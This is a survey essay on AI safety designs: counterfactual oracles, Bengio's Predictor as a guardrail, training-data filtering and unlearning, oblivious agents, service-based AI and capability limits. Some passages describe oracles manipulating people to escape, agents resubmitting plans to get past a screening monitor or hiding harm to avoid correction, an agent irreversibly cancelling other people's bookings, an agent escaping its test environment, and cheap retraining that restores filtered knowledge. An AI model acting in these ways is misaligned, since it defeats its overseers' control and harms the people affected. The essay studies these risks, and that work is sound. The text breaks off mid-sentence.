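*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to remove an oracle's incentive to steer people. It assumes that the oracle is extremely intelligent, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and that it would get the maximum reward for escaping. If people always switched it off before reading its answer, it would gain nothing by manipulating them, but it would also have no incentive to answer correctly.

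Their counterfactual oracle earns its reward only on rare, random occasions called erasures. In an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits to see what happens and scores it. The rest of the time, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. If *F* is the true value and *o* is the oracle's answer, the reward can be

$$R=\begin{cases}-(F-o)^2 & \text{if nobody reads the answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

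The best answer is the average value of *F* in a world where nobody reads it. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, a company will make a profit of 6 if the oracle's forecast stays hidden. Publishing a forecast influences investors and customers, so the profit becomes 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast:

| Situation | Forecast | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the forecast | 6 | 6 |
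| The counterfactual oracle's forecast is public | 6 | 7.8 |
| An oracle trained on public forecasts | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The last row follows from Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula, because 10.5 is the only forecast that comes true once people have read it. They trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle for 26 fictional companies. As they intended, its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones.

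The counterfactual answer is useful for a flood warning, since it tells people what will happen if nobody warns them, but it is too low for the company. The method also needs questions that a machine can score. Asking whether a treatment works helps only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Feedback is also slow. If erasures happened 1% of the time and the questions were about profits a year ahead, the oracle would get feedback on about one question in 100, a year later. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every answer.

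The automatic scorer also has to be secure, since it handles the answer even when no person does. And people must not put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that people consider safe. An oracle that can only name a company from a list is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release it, though its choice could still move that company's share price. Splitting a longer answer between two oracles is risky, because two halves that are harmless separately could form a dangerous message together. People would need to check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

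### Training a system to explain, not imitate

Both designs try to contain an oracle that would manipulate people if it benefited from doing so. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to train a system that never develops a motive to manipulate. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed "Scientist AI", which would devise theories to explain its data and use them to estimate the probability of answers to questions. They hoped it could speed up science, check the actions of AI agents and help people build more capable systems safely.

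The 2025 proposal contained no equations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, developed a more formal argument for its central component, which they call the Predictor. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that a reasoner should hold after taking all the evidence into account:

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

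Here *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context, and *D<sub>n</sub>* is a fixed dataset. The prior, *P*<sub>0</sub>, is how plausible each possible explanation of the world is before any evidence, and it is higher for simpler explanations. The answer depends only on the prior and the data, so it can be wrong, but it is not chosen to achieve a goal.

The next step is to label the data by source. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. By default, everything else goes in as a record that somebody said something. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe, which is evidence about the product but doesn't prove that it is safe. Suppose half of such products are safe, and companies describe all the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones as safe. The probability that this product is safe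 is then

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times0.8}\approx 56\%$$

A model that imitated company statements would say "safe" 90% of the time.

This also applies to text that expresses goals, such as a character's plea not to die. An imitator learns to produce such pleas, but the Predictor only has to explain why somebody wrote one. Bengio and colleagues think imitating human drives is one way language models become agents without anyone intending it, so they wouldn't build the Predictor from an existing language model.

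Most text records what people say, so the Predictor could get little practice at judging facts. For each claim someone makes, training must therefore also include the question of whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn facts this way because one fact, such as a chemical's toxicity, can explain what many people say.

### Ignoring the consequences of answers

Training on people's ratings rewards a chat model for its effect on the rater, which can teach it to flatter. The Predictor instead learns from a fixed dataset. Its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is zero only when all its answers match the posterior. Developers must never reward or select a version of the Predictor for the effects of its answers. They can add later events to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

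The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. In the bank example, it could work out that forecasts of 2% and 99% would each come true if published. A separate program, the scaffold, still has to choose between them, but it does so by following rules that people can inspect, such as publishing the less harmful forecast.

The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. People specify a harmful event *H*, and the scaffold withholds any answer that would raise its probability too much:

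$$\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{withhold})\ge\alpha$$

*Q* is the Predictor's estimate, α is the limit, and logit *p* means ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For example, raising the risk from 1% to 2% gives a logit difference of 0.70.

### Why deception would need coordination

A partly trained Predictor won't match the posterior exactly, so it might be dangerous. But to help cause a complicated harm, such as the system escaping human oversight, it would usually have to underestimate the danger on many related questions. These errors would have to be consistent with each other and with its other answers, or its loss would rise. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible Predictors make such a coordinated set of errors, and that nothing in training favors those that do.

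Their main theorem puts this as

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\le C\times R$$

*R* is the largest share that dangerous Predictors make up among randomly initialised Predictors with about the same loss. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share by. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million at every stage of training.

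To illustrate how small *R* might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor screening the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10<sup>20,000</sup> would make them all. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent. A single flaw in how a Predictor models emotional dependence could cause all 10,000, and *R* might then be closer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is only illustrative.

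The proof itself takes a few lines of algebra, and most of the uncertainty is in the assumptions:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior doesn't favour one future over another that the prior treats as equivalent | Proved |
| The risk is at most *C* × *R* | Proved, if training can't multiply the dangerous share without limit |
| *C* and *R* are small | Argued |
| With enough computation, the Predictor gets close to the posterior | Assumed |
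| Statements of fact keep the meaning people intend | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable | Assumed |

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. Nor does it cover misuse or groups of interacting Predictors.

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments and don't yet have a finished method for labelling the data. They suggest training many Predictors from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would show that *R* isn't small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that *R* is small.

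### Could an agent develop inside the Predictor?

Before his exchange with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky argued that even a question-answering system needs goals to decide what to learn and which ideas to explore. A network might also learn to plan internally because planning helps it predict, and it might then pursue aims that nobody gave it.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the network can do serious harm only by giving a coordinated set of false answers, whatever happens inside it, and that their argument already covers this case. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements to explain a prediction, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. A false explanation would often conflict with these estimates and raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that some of the network's knowledge might never be expressed in words.

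This reply depends on *C* being small. If planning makes predictions more accurate, training will favour networks that plan. If those networks are also more likely to be dangerous, training could greatly increase the share of dangerous networks without rewarding harm. Removing the reward for consequences takes away one important cause of agency, but only experiments can show whether others remain.

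Another worry is that the posterior might give weight to the theory that a hidden, hostile agent shaped the data. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Predictor would then also predict harm from that agent, which would make the guardrail stricter. This seems right as long as the Predictor's outputs accurately reflect the theory.

### Can it do research without being an agent?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a system can design experiments from probabilities alone, even though choosing which experiments to run looks like agency. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Experiment A has the same chance of success under both, so its result can't help to choose between them. Experiment B succeeds 90% of the time under the first theory and 10% under the second, so its result provides about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right. A short program could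 use the Predictor's probabilities to rank experiments like these.

People would still have to limit the program's choices, because the most informative way to study a virus might be to release it. In 2012, Karnofsky proposed that the tool recommend collecting more data and explain why, leaving people to decide. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold search databases or run simulations, and give the results to the Predictor as evidence. They wouldn't train the Predictor on feedback from its own actions, because that would bring back the incentive to steer. They haven't tested whether a system with this restriction could do research as well as agents trained by trial and error.

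### Using the Predictor to screen an agent

Bengio and colleagues accept that people can build an agent around the Predictor. A program could repeatedly query the Predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carry it out, which is Karnofsky's tool with the second step changed. The agent's goal would at least be written where people could read it, but the theorem wouldn't show that the agent was safe.

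They would also use the Predictor to screen actions proposed by other agents. In an example from Lu and Bengio, an agent proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Another program compares these estimates with limits that people have set, and then allows the patch, requests a new plan or refers the decision to a person. Unlike the proof checkers in the previous section, this check can be used on actions that nobody has described in formal logic, but the Predictor's estimates can be wrong.

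A gate like this might have caught some ordinary failures. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other people's places, removed the person at the front and then couldn't undo the change. A Predictor wouldn't need superhuman knowledge to foresee who would lose out, but the gate would have blocked the action only if somebody had counted that loss as harm.

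A more capable agent would be harder for the Predictor to screen. Because the Predictor can make mistakes, the agent is more likely to get a harmful plan approved if it can submit many versions. Limiting the number of attempts would help, as would treating repeated refusals as a warning sign. The agent could also look for ways to cause damage that the definition of harm left out. Lu and Bengio therefore want other safeguards around the Predictor, including tight permissions, independent checks and a monitor that the agent can't detect or alter.

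## Does it help to keep knowledge from the system?

A monitor that an agent can't detect works partly by keeping the agent ignorant, and some safeguards withhold much more knowledge. Developers can leave dangerous subjects, such as how to make a virus more contagious, out of a system's training so that it can't teach them to an attacker or use them itself. They can limit what it learns about how people think, which should make it worse at manipulating people. They can also withhold information about the system itself, such as how its reward works, to make the reward harder to game, and leave out stories about AI systems rebelling, which it might otherwise copy.

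### Leaving dangerous subjects out of training

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch with most text on dangerous biology removed. They collected key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. Their strict filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. A looser version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless in the final stage.

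The team tested the models on questions about related but fairly harmless facts. A model can score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so in one version the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects, reading and common sense didn't noticeably fall.

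Filters also remove a lot of useful text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of the hazardous documents, but when it does, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

A filtered model can still use what it reads. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous text, prevented this. But no defence worked against an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the documents.

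### How hard is it to put the knowledge back?

Circuit breaking is a form of unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge after training. It matched filtering on many of the tests, but quickly stopped working when the team trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after such training. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on dangerous biology, more than ten times as much as the models that had undergone unlearning.

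In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many tokens of text on the missing subject a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The figures come from this experiment and a separate one by Shilov and colleagues.

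| Method | Biology experiment | Medicine experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 13 million | 0.15 million (on top of filtering) |
| Filtering | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Newer method | 92 million (separate storage) | 2.09 million (suppression) |

The two columns can't be compared, because the models and texts differed. Suppression held up about 20 times as long as filtering, but two million tokens is roughly the length of twenty novels and about 0.01% of the model's training data.

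Retraining is also cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. This reduced the larger models' performance more, but about $80 of computing restored the lost performance. An attacker's main expense may be finding suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

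In some results, filtering works better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases about medicine from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. They could still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, so a model doesn't have to understand a subject to learn to avoid it.

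Filtering training data removes knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead store each sensitive subject in its own small module. Text about viruses always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the network. Deleting the module leaves a model that performs much like one trained on filtered data. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, one training run can produce sixteen versions of the model, and a vetted laboratory could use a version that includes virology.

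Labelling mistakes also do less harm with separate storage. In a test by Shilov and colleagues with English and Spanish stories, the rest of the network learned only as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as it normally would from 965,000. Once a model starts storing Spanish in one place, it tends to store more there. Anthropic, which worked on the modular method, calls the results preliminary and hasn't used the method in a production model.

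Most of this research is about people who misuse models. When the concern is an agent's own alignment, filtering removes some means of doing harm but doesn't change the agent's goals. It can also cause accidents. If the agent told to paint every car pink knew nothing about poisons, it couldn't make one, but it also couldn't tell which paints were toxic.

### A system that can't model people

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes Yudkowsky's idea for an AI that understands materials and technology very well but models minds only in a few approved ways. Arbital compares it to a follower of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, from a time when scientists avoided discussing people's inner lives. The restriction would make it harder for the AI to manipulate people. It also addresses Yudkowsky's worry that a very detailed model of a person might itself be a person, whom the AI could mistreat.

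The designers would need to detect when the AI began to model a person, even indirectly. People could approve each new subject, but an AI that proposed one every second would send them 86,400 requests a day. Yudkowsky admits that the restriction is very severe and that most of the work on making the AI accept correction would remain.

In a comment on the proposal, Christiano doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that people could control until it started thinking about them. He thought such an AI would be a sign that something was deeply wrong and would cause trouble one way or another.

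In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant give a better reason for the restriction. They argue that it makes people's checks more informative. Their example is an AI asked to design a city's transport system. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good to reviewers probably is good. If it also models the reviewers, the design may look good only because the AI has learned what looks good to them.

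Suppose half of all designs are bad, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. If an AI that models the reviewers can get 60% of its bad designs approved, that chance falls to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6}=60\%$$

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. An AI that accidentally minimises its score instead of maximising it could do far more damage if the score measured human welfare than if it measured success at puzzles.

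Keeping knowledge about people from a system is difficult and limits what it can do. A transport system is for people, so it's hard even to describe the task without describing them. Abstract puzzles also reveal something about whoever wrote them. Nobody knows how to turn a vague request into a precise objective without a model of what the person means.

That last drawback seems decisive for general agents, which have to infer what a short instruction leaves out. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that training in computer-generated worlds would be less likely to produce models of people than training on human writing, but language models are trained on human writing. The restriction makes more sense for a system that proves theorems or designs materials.

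### Agents that don't know their purpose

Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes an "oblivious" agent that has a reason not to learn its own goal. The goal is in a sealed program that scores possible outcomes. The agent can't look inside, and it forgets the score of each outcome once it has chosen it. It also loses points for whatever it learns about the goal:

$$u=u'-k(u')$$

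Here *u*′ is the hidden goal's score and *k* measures how much the agent knows about that goal. When people correct the agent, they tell it what it did wrong, which reveals something about the goal and lowers the agent's score. The agent therefore tries to work out what its designers want and do that, so they never need to correct it. Garcia argues that this works whatever the hidden goal is.

Suppose a harmful plan scores 10 on the hidden goal and a harmless plan scores 6. The agent thinks it can conceal the harm with probability *p*, and a correction would cost it *k* points. It prefers the harmless plan only if

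$$10-(1-p)\,k<6,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k>\frac{4}{1-p}$$

Deterring an agent that is 99% sure it won't be caught takes a penalty above 400, and deterring one that is 99.99% sure takes a penalty above 40,000. Garcia is right that some penalty is large enough unless the agent is certain it won't be caught. But the designers have to choose the penalty before they know how good the agent will become at concealment.

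A large penalty also gives the agent a strong motive to prevent correction. Garcia expects the penalty to deter this in the same way it deters deception, but accepts that the agent might try to change what its designers want. Garcia reports no experiments, arguing that no agent could yet model people well enough. The design therefore depends on knowledge of people that a behaviorist genie lacks.

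### Removing the motive instead of the knowledge

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let the agent know about people but remove its incentive to influence them. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent gets no credit for results that it achieves by changing the delicate part. In simplified form, it chooses the action

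$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\left[U(a,\,Z_{\text{default}})\right]$$

where *U* is its usual reward and *Z*<sub>default</sub> is how the delicate part would turn out if the agent had taken some default action.

In one test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The new agent evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent observes that the path is clear and takes the short way.

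The second test simulated a website that recommends articles. The method slowed the change in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it. The simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations shifted their tastes somewhat. The method therefore helps only where accidental influence is mostly harmless. Designers also need to estimate how the delicate part would have developed on its own, which is easy in a simulation but very hard for a country's politics.

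### Training without stories about AI misbehaviour

Language models' training data includes a lot of text about AI systems that lie, seek power or resist shutdown. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text makes models behave worse in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on ordinary data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

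The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The artificial documents covered situations from one set of questions but not from the other. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action:

| Training data | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
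| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Most of the benefit remained when the team added the examples only in the last tenth of this training, and average scores on ordinary tests fell by at most four percentage points.

All four models then had the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When the prompt also told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%. The model with bad examples now did better than the ordinary one too. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, hiding such examples from a model could sometimes leave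 it less aligned.

These were multiple-choice questions, so the answers show how a model predicts an AI assistant would act more than what an agent would do over hours of work. The results still fit O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering works best for precise facts found in few documents, and less well for general tendencies such as toxicity.

### Can the system work out what nobody told it?

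A general reasoner can infer things that its developers left out. According to Rathi and Radford, the early language model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. An agent with a goal may also have a reason to look for what is missing. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to draw an agent's decision, goal and surroundings as a diagram and see which facts the agent could have an incentive to observe. In one example, a program that assesses job applications shouldn't use the applicant's ethnicity. Deleting that field may not be enough, because names and addresses are evidence of ethnicity.

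This objection is strongest for knowledge about people. Nearly everything an agent deals with, from traffic to emails, contains evidence about how people behave. If the agent's reward depends on their approval, it also has a constant incentive to use that evidence. The talk *Gradient Routing* warns that punishing the agent for showing such knowledge may only teach it to hide what it knows. As an alternative, the talk describes letting the model learn the knowledge but controlling where in the network it is stored. Path-specific objectives avoid the problem because they don't depend on the agent's ignorance.

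It is also hard to keep an agent ignorant of itself. Its instructions and tools can reveal that it is an AI system and what people use it for. An agent that has never read about shutdown could still work out that it can't finish its task while switched off. Removing stories about AI misbehaviour can reduce imitation, but it can't stop an agent from reaching the same ideas by planning. Garcia's agent, by contrast, has a reason not to investigate its goal, but it will still learn from people who correct it.

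Keeping knowledge from an agent probably works better when the agent can't easily work it out for itself. For example, researchers learned from experiments which mutations let a flu virus spread through the air between mammals. These mutations are hard to deduce, so an agent without a laboratory or access to the papers would struggle to identify them. But an agent that programs well can test its guesses about hacking on a computer and get an answer in seconds, so removing papers on cybersecurity probably wouldn't keep it ignorant for long.

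An agent with internet access can also look up much of what a filter removed, so filtering works best when someone controls what the agent reads. In an online discussion of the modular method from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, one person argued in a reply that a company running its own model can watch for dangerous documents and step in before the model uses them. Nobody can do this reliably for a model that anyone can download and run privately.

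## Could narrower or less capable systems take the place of general agents?

Filters, permissions and shutdown training all restrict a general agent. Developers could instead build a system with only the abilities it needs for one kind of work.

The Go program AlphaGo shows how much easier a narrow task makes alignment. On its turn, AlphaGo can place a stone on an empty point of a 361-point board, pass or resign. It can fail by making an illegal move, running out of time or losing, and a short program can detect all three. Its designers couldn't predict its moves, and one move baffled top players in 2016, but even that move only placed a stone on an empty point.

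A program like this has built-in limits on its objective, actions and knowledge. Its objective is exact and ends with the game, its possible actions fit on a list, and it represents nothing except the board. Being switched off mid-game would stop it from winning, but it can't represent that, let alone prevent it. Aguirre describes narrow AI as similar to ordinary software in predictability and scope. General-purpose AI is harder to predict. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text, and it picked up many abilities they had neither predicted nor intended.

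Limiting a system to a few actions isn't enough to make it safe, though. A self-driving car can do little more than steer, accelerate and brake, but it does so on public roads, where nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Go is easy because nothing outside the board matters to the game. Most of the work people want to give general agents is more like driving.

### Many services in place of one agent

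A narrow system does one job, so replacing a general agent would take many of them. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed doing this with Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that does a limited task within fixed limits on time and resources.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator could draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but it would only turn one text into another. He therefore accepts systems that know almost everything, provided their tasks are bounded. He also expects hard optimisation to help, because a system trained for both quality and efficiency would waste computing power if it thought about anything except translation. He uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to support his case, arguing that if any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal,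 it can serve small goals that give no reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown.

The generality comes from services that develop new services. Suppose a farmer wants a system that recognises crop diseases. Some services would interpret the request and ask about anything unclear, while others would suggest designs, build and test the system, and monitor it in use. The finished crop system couldn't develop AI itself. Drexler thinks this leaves little incentive to build a general agent that rewrites itself, because such an agent would be harder to build and would add nothing useful. That seems too optimistic, since someone who wants to earn money with as little supervision as possible could find an agent with an open-ended goal very valuable.

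AI has also developed differently from what many readers took Drexler to expect. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* points out that his report neglected foundation models, which are large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Its author had taken the report to mean that each task in the economy would have a separate model, trained from scratch. Today a translation service and a coding service may be the same network with different instructions. AlphaGo can only play Go, but a general network that only translates is kept to that task by its training, instructions and permissions, so the limit is only as strong as they are. Drexler's update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, extends his model to language models and still treats general intelligence as a property of the whole system of services.

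### Would the services add up to an agent?

People often object that a system made of many capable parts would itself behave as one powerful agent. Drexler calls the case for this "extraordinarily weak". He points out that even if every part is perfectly rational, the whole needn't maximise anything.

A voting example shows why. Suppose three services rank three plans for painting cars:

| Service | Best | Middle | Worst |
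|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | A |
| Safety | C | A | B |

A group that decides by majority vote can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function fits those preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. Drexler wants AI services to compete and check one another, with some proposing plans and others looking for flaws. He thinks collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

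This shows that a collection of services doesn't have to be an agent, but it could still become one. For example, a manager service could be told to keep calling other services until every car is pink. Each call would be bounded, but the whole system would have the same goal as the single agent and could pursue it for just as long. The scaffolding around today's language-model agents already works roughly this way.

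Drexler would presumably reply that a system with such a manager doesn't follow his model. He presents CAIS partly as a description of how people develop AI and partly as advice on how they should. The advice is sound, since a person who chooses each next task can see where the work is heading, but developers can still add the manager. Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study, and says his approach mitigates the problem of controlling general agents without solving it.

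### A law that permits only tools

Aguirre doesn't expect developers to stop at tools by choice, so he wants governments to make them. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he sorts systems by whether they are highly autonomous, general and intelligent:

| High on | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| One property | An auction-bidding bot, a small language model, AlphaGo | Permitted |
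| Two properties | A capable general system that only answers questions | Permitted, with major efforts to manage the risk |
| All three | Full artificial general intelligence, superintelligence | Forbidden until developers can guarantee safety |

He would also allow people to combine several systems into something highly general and capable, as long as no single part came close to the forbidden region and people could monitor how the parts worked together. This resembles Drexler's proposal, and the manager service would be a problem here too.

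People would have to stay closely involved in what a tool does and make the important decisions themselves. Where a system did act alone, its developers would have to guarantee limits on its actions. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability of failure with a reason to believe it. Such guarantees are normal in other safety-critical fields but very demanding for a general agent. To show by testing alone that serious failures happen in fewer than one task in a million, a developer would need about three million representative tests without a failure. Aguirre hopes mathematical proof can help provide such guarantees, though he calls that a very ambitious programme.

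Keep the Future Human lists four measures for enforcing the policy:

- Governments would track how much computing power developers use.
- Law and hardware would cap the computing power available to any AI system.
- Developers of highly autonomous, general and capable AI would face strict legal liability.
- Safety and security requirements would increase with a system's capability and risk.

The caps are the easiest of these to check, but computing power is only a proxy for danger. A cap would treat a question-answering system and an agent alike if training them took the same computing power, and it wouldn't stop anyone from giving tools to a smaller model. It would also weaken as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, then after two years a developer could stay under the cap while training a model that would originally have needed nine times the limit. Mowshowitz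 (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment from METR that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from such gains in efficiency. The policy would therefore depend heavily on the liability rules and safety requirements, which someone would have to apply case by case.

Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without general agents, and calls this a real drawback. He replies that people can build such agents later if they find a safe way, but may not be able to undo a disaster. He also thinks tools are probably manageable as long as they stay about as powerful as the best systems of March 2025, but developers have since built much more powerful ones.

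### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern doubts that AI development will stay limited to tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful and learn better.

Part of the argument about usefulness is arithmetic. If people take up a share *h* of the time a job needs, and AI does the rest *s* times faster than before, the whole job speeds up by

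$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

With *h* = 10% and *s* = 100, the job gets about nine times faster. While people keep their share, it can never get more than ten times faster, however fast the AI becomes. As AI improves, the person becomes the main cause of delay, so the benefit of removing them grows. People may also stop adding much to the quality of the work. Gwern describes chess contests between people playing with computer help. At first the person chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, were increasingly causing the teams to lose.

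His argument about learning is that some information is more useful than the rest, so a system that can choose what to study, which experiment to run or how long to think will learn more from the same effort. He adds a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer.

The proof is correct, but it compares only performance, and a tool's advantage is supposed to be safety. Many of Gwern's examples also aren't agents in the sense that matters for alignment. He counts a network as taking an action when it gives more weight to one part of a sentence, which a translation system can do without pursuing any outcome in the world. The way a system learns doesn't determine what it does afterwards. Drexler points out that developers can use reinforcement learning to produce a system that performs only a bounded task.

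Recent history supports Gwern's point about usefulness. In 2025, Aguirre could still write that most AI systems left key decisions to people. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of research tasks of a few hours' length without help, twice the share in March, and about a quarter of sampled Codex users had delegated a full day's work at least once. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of a book on AI risk, says companies make AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

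These figures come mostly from software and AI research, where results are relatively easy to check, so they are weaker evidence about medicine or law. Most of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed also still needed a person to step in.

The evidence on learning is more mixed. The networks inside today's agents first learned by predicting a fixed collection of text, which involves no choices about the world. But reinforcement learning, in which they learn from their own attempts, then made them much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage. On a general measure of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

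Using tools instead of agents therefore carries the kind of safety tax that worried Thorstad, and the tax probably grows as agents improve. A company that accepts this tax voluntarily can lose customers to one that doesn't. Aguirre's policy could still be right, but it would have to bind every major developer.

### Limiting how capable AI becomes

Some of those developers have begun to discuss shared limits. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reported in October that limits on how smart a model may be were a major topic at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed such limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

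*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) describes a proposal for labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before exceeding each limit. The article quotes the proposal's backers as warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

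Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. It says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism of the current text is fair, though OpenAI says its caution has already hurt it competitively. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its test environment.

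Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the *i*th of *N* tokens a probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, then

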